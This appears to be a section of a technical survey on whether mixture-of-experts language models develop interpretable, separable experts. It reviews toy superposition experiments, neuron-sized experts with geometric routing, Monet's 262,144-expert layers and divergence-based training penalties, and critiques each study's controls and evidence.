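Hard routing alone doesn't give experts separate jobs. Any such separation must also depend on other choices, such as the number and size of experts in each layer and the training objective. Most of the models discussed so far have 32 to 128 experts per layer, numbers their developers chose for quality and speed. A few researchers have instead built models with far more experts, or trained experts specifically to do separate jobs.

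### What the counting argument shows

If text contains more kinds of input than a layer has experts, some experts must take several kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds and 64 experts. If each kind always goes to one expert, some expert must take at least 16 kinds. If each kind always goes to eight experts, as it might in OLMoE, each expert takes 125 kinds on average.

This doesn't tell us whether the kinds that share an expert are related, so the argument isn't evidence for superposed specialisation.

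The result also depends on how finely we divide the text. An expert that runs on the names of months handles one kind of input if we group the months together, or twelve if we count each month separately. And the argument applies only to single experts, not to combinations of them. In each layer, OLMoE can choose among 4.4 billion sets of eight experts, enough to give every kind of input its own set.

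Adding experts doesn't automatically give each one its own job, either. With 10,000 experts, one active per token and perfect load balancing, each expert receives 0.01% of the tokens. If commas make up 4% of the text, handling them takes at least 400 experts. Many experts would then share one job, where before each expert had many, and the natural unit might be the group that shares it.

### Clean features in a toy model

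Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied these questions in toy models where they controlled the features. Each input is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability *S* and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The selected expert compresses the input *x* to *m* numbers and tries to rebuild it:

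rebuilt *x* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

*W* is the expert's own matrix, *b* is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If *m* is smaller than *n*, the expert has to leave out some features or let them overlap (superposition).

The researchers compared a dense model with 100 features and 20 dimensions with MoE models that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Dense models tend to pack more features into each dimension as features become rarer. The MoE models stayed closer to one feature per dimension, and those with more experts had less superposition.

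This tidiness came partly from the MoE models leaving features out, since the dense model reconstructed the inputs more accurately at every level of sparsity. The dense model also used all 20 dimensions on every input, while the MoE models used four or five.

The measure of superposition may be another problem. It is Σ *p*ₑ‖*W*ₑ‖²/(*km*), where ‖*W*ₑ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of expert *e*'s matrix. Chaudhari and colleagues describe *p*ₑ both as the probability that expert *e* runs and as its average gate weight, but the probabilities add up to *k* and the gate weights to 1. If they used the gate weights, dividing by *k* would understate superposition by a factor of two in the model with 10 experts and by a factor of five in the model with 20, which alone could produce the trend they report.

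Another experiment illustrates Lasy and colleagues' point that an expert can represent its features cleanly and still run on unrelated inputs. The researchers trained 100 models with 100 features and 10 experts of 10 dimensions each. They counted the features each expert represented without overlap and measured how often the router selected that expert.

| Clean features | Experts | Selected on average | Selected when these features are present | Selected when only these are present |
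| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 461 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 387 | 9.6% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 138 | 9.6% | 30.3% | 95.7% |
| 3 or 4 | 14 | 1.4% to 8.4% | 14.7% to 40.2% | 100% |

An input usually contains several features, but the router has to choose one expert for all of them. An expert that represented one feature cleanly therefore missed 82% of the inputs containing that feature, and ran on many inputs because of other features. Each expert that started with five random features ended up representing only the most important of them cleanly.

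The toy features are statistically independent, so no two are more closely related than any others. The experiment therefore can't show whether real experts group related features.

Chaudhari and colleagues also describe an MoE model that avoids superposition entirely when at most *a* features are present at once. It has one expert for every combination of *a* features, so with 100 features and *a* = 5 it needs about 75 million experts. If five experts could run together, each handling one feature, 100 experts would be enough. This is a reason to build models from many small experts and run several at once.

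### Experts the size of a neuron

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, did this in language models with eight layers of 1,024 experts each. Each expert measures the hidden state along one direction, applies a smooth nonlinear function and writes the result along another direction. That makes it a single neuron with its own routing and only 2,048 weights.

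The two models are designs from *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, by the same researchers. One runs 12 experts at once, and the other runs four at a time in three rounds. The router reduces the hidden state to a list of 64 numbers and selects the experts whose own learned lists, called centroids, are closest to it in angle.

The researchers call these experts "monosemantic by construction", but their own inspection doesn't support this, even though each expert has only one output direction. They listed the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts most favours, and judged about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic. One specialist favours "before", "after" and "prior", and another favours European capitals.

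The word "bank" went to mostly different experts in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The paper reports that 86% of the experts differed, which corresponds to one shared expert out of four in each of the first two rounds. In the third round, the two uses shared two experts. This is only one pair of phrases, and there is no comparison between different sentences that both use "bank" to mean a river bank, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the word's meaning.

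In the first of the study's several interventions, Ternovtsii and Bilak set the weights of the most heavily weighted expert to zero, one layer at a time. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is 0 when the next-word probabilities stay the same and grows as they change more. The largest value was 0.468, on the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", where the probability of "brain" fell from 15.6% to 3.9%.

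They report no matched control for this test. Only 12 neurons run in each layer, so removing the one with the largest weight removes a substantial part of the layer's output. Removing another active one with a similar weight might change the predictions as much.

The second test barred one expert and let another take its place. Barring an expert for time words lowered the probability of those words by 34%, and barring one for place names lowered theirs by 23%. Barring experts for numbers and connecting words had almost no effect, probably because those experts rarely ran on the test prompts. Barring a randomly chosen expert as a control had exactly zero effect, but such an expert has only about a 1% chance of running on a given token, so barring it usually changes nothing. A better control would bar another expert that the router had selected.

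The largest effects came from steering, in which the researchers moved the router's position towards an expert's centroid. Steering towards a time expert raised the probability of time words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. Relative increases can be large when the starting probability is tiny, but in one comparison the probability rose from 0.17 to 0.49, which is also large in absolute terms.

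But steering also affects other experts, because moving the position changes every expert's score in that layer and makes the target's neighbours more likely to run. The researchers report no control that moves the position by the same distance in a random direction. They show that steering in different layers combines well. Steering towards time words in layer 4 and numbers in layer 7 had effects of 567% and 19% separately, and 513% and 18% together. Two targets in layer 4 interfered with each other much more.

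Linear routers allowed comparable steering, with an increase of 293% for place names, so control over the output doesn't depend on cosine routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak see the advantage of cosine routing as transparency, because anyone can read an expert's role from its centroid. But they identified the roles in their dictionary from the experts' output directions, which are just as visible with a linear router.

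All of these results come from models with 76 to 84 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia articles. They show that some neuron-sized experts have describable effects, but they are much weaker evidence about experts with thousands of neurons.

### A quarter of a million experts from 1,024 parts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, increased the number of experts to 262,144 per layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so they build each expert from two halves. In one version, a layer has 512 first halves *U*ᵢ and 512 second halves *V*ⱼ, and any pair makes an expert:

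*E*ᵢⱼ(*x*) = *V*ⱼ*σ*(*U*ᵢ*x* + *b*ᵢ) + *c*ⱼ

Here *σ* is a nonlinear function, and *b*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ are offsets. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs. A second version, which splits each expert lengthwise instead, performs better.

The router scores the halves separately and multiplies their weights. Suppose it gives first halves 1 and 2 weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and second halves 8 and 9 weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Four experts then run:

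| | Second half 8 | Second half 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half 1 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| First half 2 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

This choice can't activate experts (1, 8) and (2, 9) without the other two, although the model makes several such choices per token. Each expert also shares each of its halves with 511 other experts. Monet's experts are therefore less independent than ordinary ones and in some ways resemble expert sets or paths.

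Many of the experts still look specialised. Park and colleagues show one that is active on the names of US states, one on "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another on "Bay" in "Bayesian". These examples come from each expert's strongest activations, so they don't show what else the expert does. In an example they published with their code, between 11 and 102 experts are active on each token of "City and County of San Francisco".

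To test specialisation, the researchers assigned an expert to one of 14 exam domains if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, about a third of the experts qualified. They then removed each domain's experts and retested the model on all 14 domains. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points in the targeted domain and only about 0.2 in the others. When targeted, chemistry fell by 5.5 points and history by 2.1.

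The paper doesn't report removing random experts, but removing other domains' experts is a reasonable substitute. Removing any one of those 13 groups usually did little harm to chemistry, although some were larger than the chemistry group. The main weakness is the exam, on which a model of this size scores about 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. A change of a few points can also come from very few answers, as in engineering, where the fall of 4.1 points is six questions out of 145.

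The results for programming languages are clearer. In a model trained on code, removing a language's experts lowered success in that language by 9 to 31 points and in the other five by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average. An answer counted as a success if at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests. In the printed examples, the altered model was asked to complete a Python function and sometimes wrote a shell script or something like C. This suggests that the Python experts may mainly keep the model writing in Python, rather than hold its knowledge of programming.

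These removals are also very large, at 118,407 experts for history and 175,082 for JavaScript, counting each expert once for every four layers because those layers share their routing. JavaScript had the most experts removed and the smallest drop. So the removals show that large groups of experts have separable roles, much as the Arabic family does in Command A+, but not that every expert in a group is needed.

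Monet performs somewhat worse than a dense model of the same size trained on the same data. Its better version averages 47.8% on eight tests, compared with 48.4% for the dense model. For models of about 4 billion parameters, the averages are 51.1% and 52.0%. Inserting sparse autoencoders into a finished model causes much larger losses. Doing so at the feed-forward outputs of Gemma 2 2B lowered the average from 57.1% to 47.3%.

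Monet also doesn't save computation by skipping unused experts, as MoE models usually do. Skipping is impractical with so many combinations, so the layer computes all the parts and then sets most of the weights to zero. The 1.4-billion-parameter version needs about 8% more computation than the dense model.

### Changing the training instead

More experts may not be necessary if training can make a moderate number of them more distinct. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared cosine and linear routers in four-layer models with 256 experts per layer. Models with either router had the same training recipe, including a penalty that keeps each expert's average routing probability within a narrow range. Training began with one or two active experts per token and later used four.

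Coherence here is how similar in meaning an expert's 20 main tokens are, as scored by a separate language model. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Active experts, early → later | Router | Perplexity | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 → 4 | Linear | 12.45 | 0.361 |
| 1 → 4 | Cosine | 12.57 | 0.362 |
| 2 → 4 | Linear | 12.57 | 0.325 |
| 2 → 4 | Cosine | 12.52 | 0.326 |

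Starting with one active expert affected coherence, but the router made almost no difference. An expert that runs alone has to produce a useful output, which may lead it to learn a more self-contained function. The researchers credit the whole recipe, but this comparison supports only the early one-expert phase. They also compared balancing penalties, but measured perplexity and unused experts rather than coherence.

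Doubling the number of experts from 128 to 256 didn't help either. Coherence went from 0.362 to 0.363 with one expert active early on, and from 0.329 to 0.328 with two. This is the most direct comparison of expert numbers, but these are single runs on a small model, and coherence of the main tokens is only part of what makes an expert a good unit.

The kind of specialisation also matters. Three language models classed 44% to 54% of the experts as mainly syntactic (handling things like punctuation, suffixes and function words) and only 18% to 37% as mainly semantic.

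A more forceful method is to train the router to separate labelled kinds of text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, average the routing probabilities over each domain in a training batch. They compare the averages for every pair of domains using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. The penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of this divergence, with a tiny constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

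With two experts and two domains of equal size, it works like this:

| Domain A's routing | Domain B's routing | Divergence | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 18.4 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0.4 |

Each expert receives half of the total traffic in every row, so ordinary load balancing is satisfied even when the domains are completely mixed. The new penalty is lowest for the last row.

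The researchers trained models with 3, 8 and 15 billion parameters on English, Chinese and mathematical text. They used either these three labels or 49 narrower topics. In the largest model, the average score on seven tests was 35.6% without the penalty, 36.3% with three labels and 36.7% with 49 topics. The gains were smaller in the other models, and the smallest model scored slightly lower with three labels than without the penalty. The paper reports no repeated runs, so differences this small could be partly due to chance.

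They also shuffled the router's rows in one layer at a time. In most layers of the largest model, this raised perplexity more when training had included the penalty. The rise was greatest in layer 4 of the model trained with 49 labels. These results suggest that the experts had become harder to interchange. They are better evidence than the more distinct routing patterns the researchers also show, because the penalty rewards those patterns directly.

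That would make them better units by the replacement test, but they could still fail the description test. An expert that handles only Chinese text may do many unrelated things with it. The labels also come from the developers, so the penalty pushes the model toward dividing text their way, whether or not that division is the most useful for the model.

### Would the results carry over to deployed models?

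The designs with the most experts may be too inefficient to deploy, in which case they tell us little about the models people use. This objection is serious for Monet, which needs more computation than a dense model. However, large deployed models have also moved towards sparser routing, for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Herbst and colleagues found cleaner neurons in models with sparser routing, although those models also had more experts to choose from.

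The table compares the share of experts that run on each token with the size of an expert. For the first three models, dividing all the parameters among the experts gives an upper limit on each expert's size.

| Model | Experts per layer | Active share | Parameters per expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 12.5% | at most 7 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 6.3% | at most 5 million |
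| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 1.6% | at most 70 million |
| Semantic anchors | 256 | 1.6% | about 260,000 |
| Geometric routing | 1,024 | 1.2% | 2,048 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 run about as small a share of their experts as the two research designs (1.8% for Kimi K3). But their developers made them sparser by adding experts, not by shrinking each one to a neuron. An expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have over 30,000 times as many parameters as one in the geometric-routing models, so it has room for many more mechanisms.

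Sparser routing can also considerably reduce the number of jobs an expert does and still leave it with many. Suppose an expert runs on every example of a kind of text that makes up one token in 10,000. If tokens were spread evenly across experts, that text would make up 0.08% of the expert's traffic in OLMoE and 0.6% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so nearly all of its traffic would be other text in both models.

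The efficiency objection hardly applies to the divergence penalty, which uses experts of ordinary size and slowed training by only about 2% in the largest model. But the models were trained on only 100 billion tokens, compared with about 5 trillion for OLMoE. With that much more data, a router might learn to separate the domains without the penalty, or sharing experts between domains might turn out to work better.
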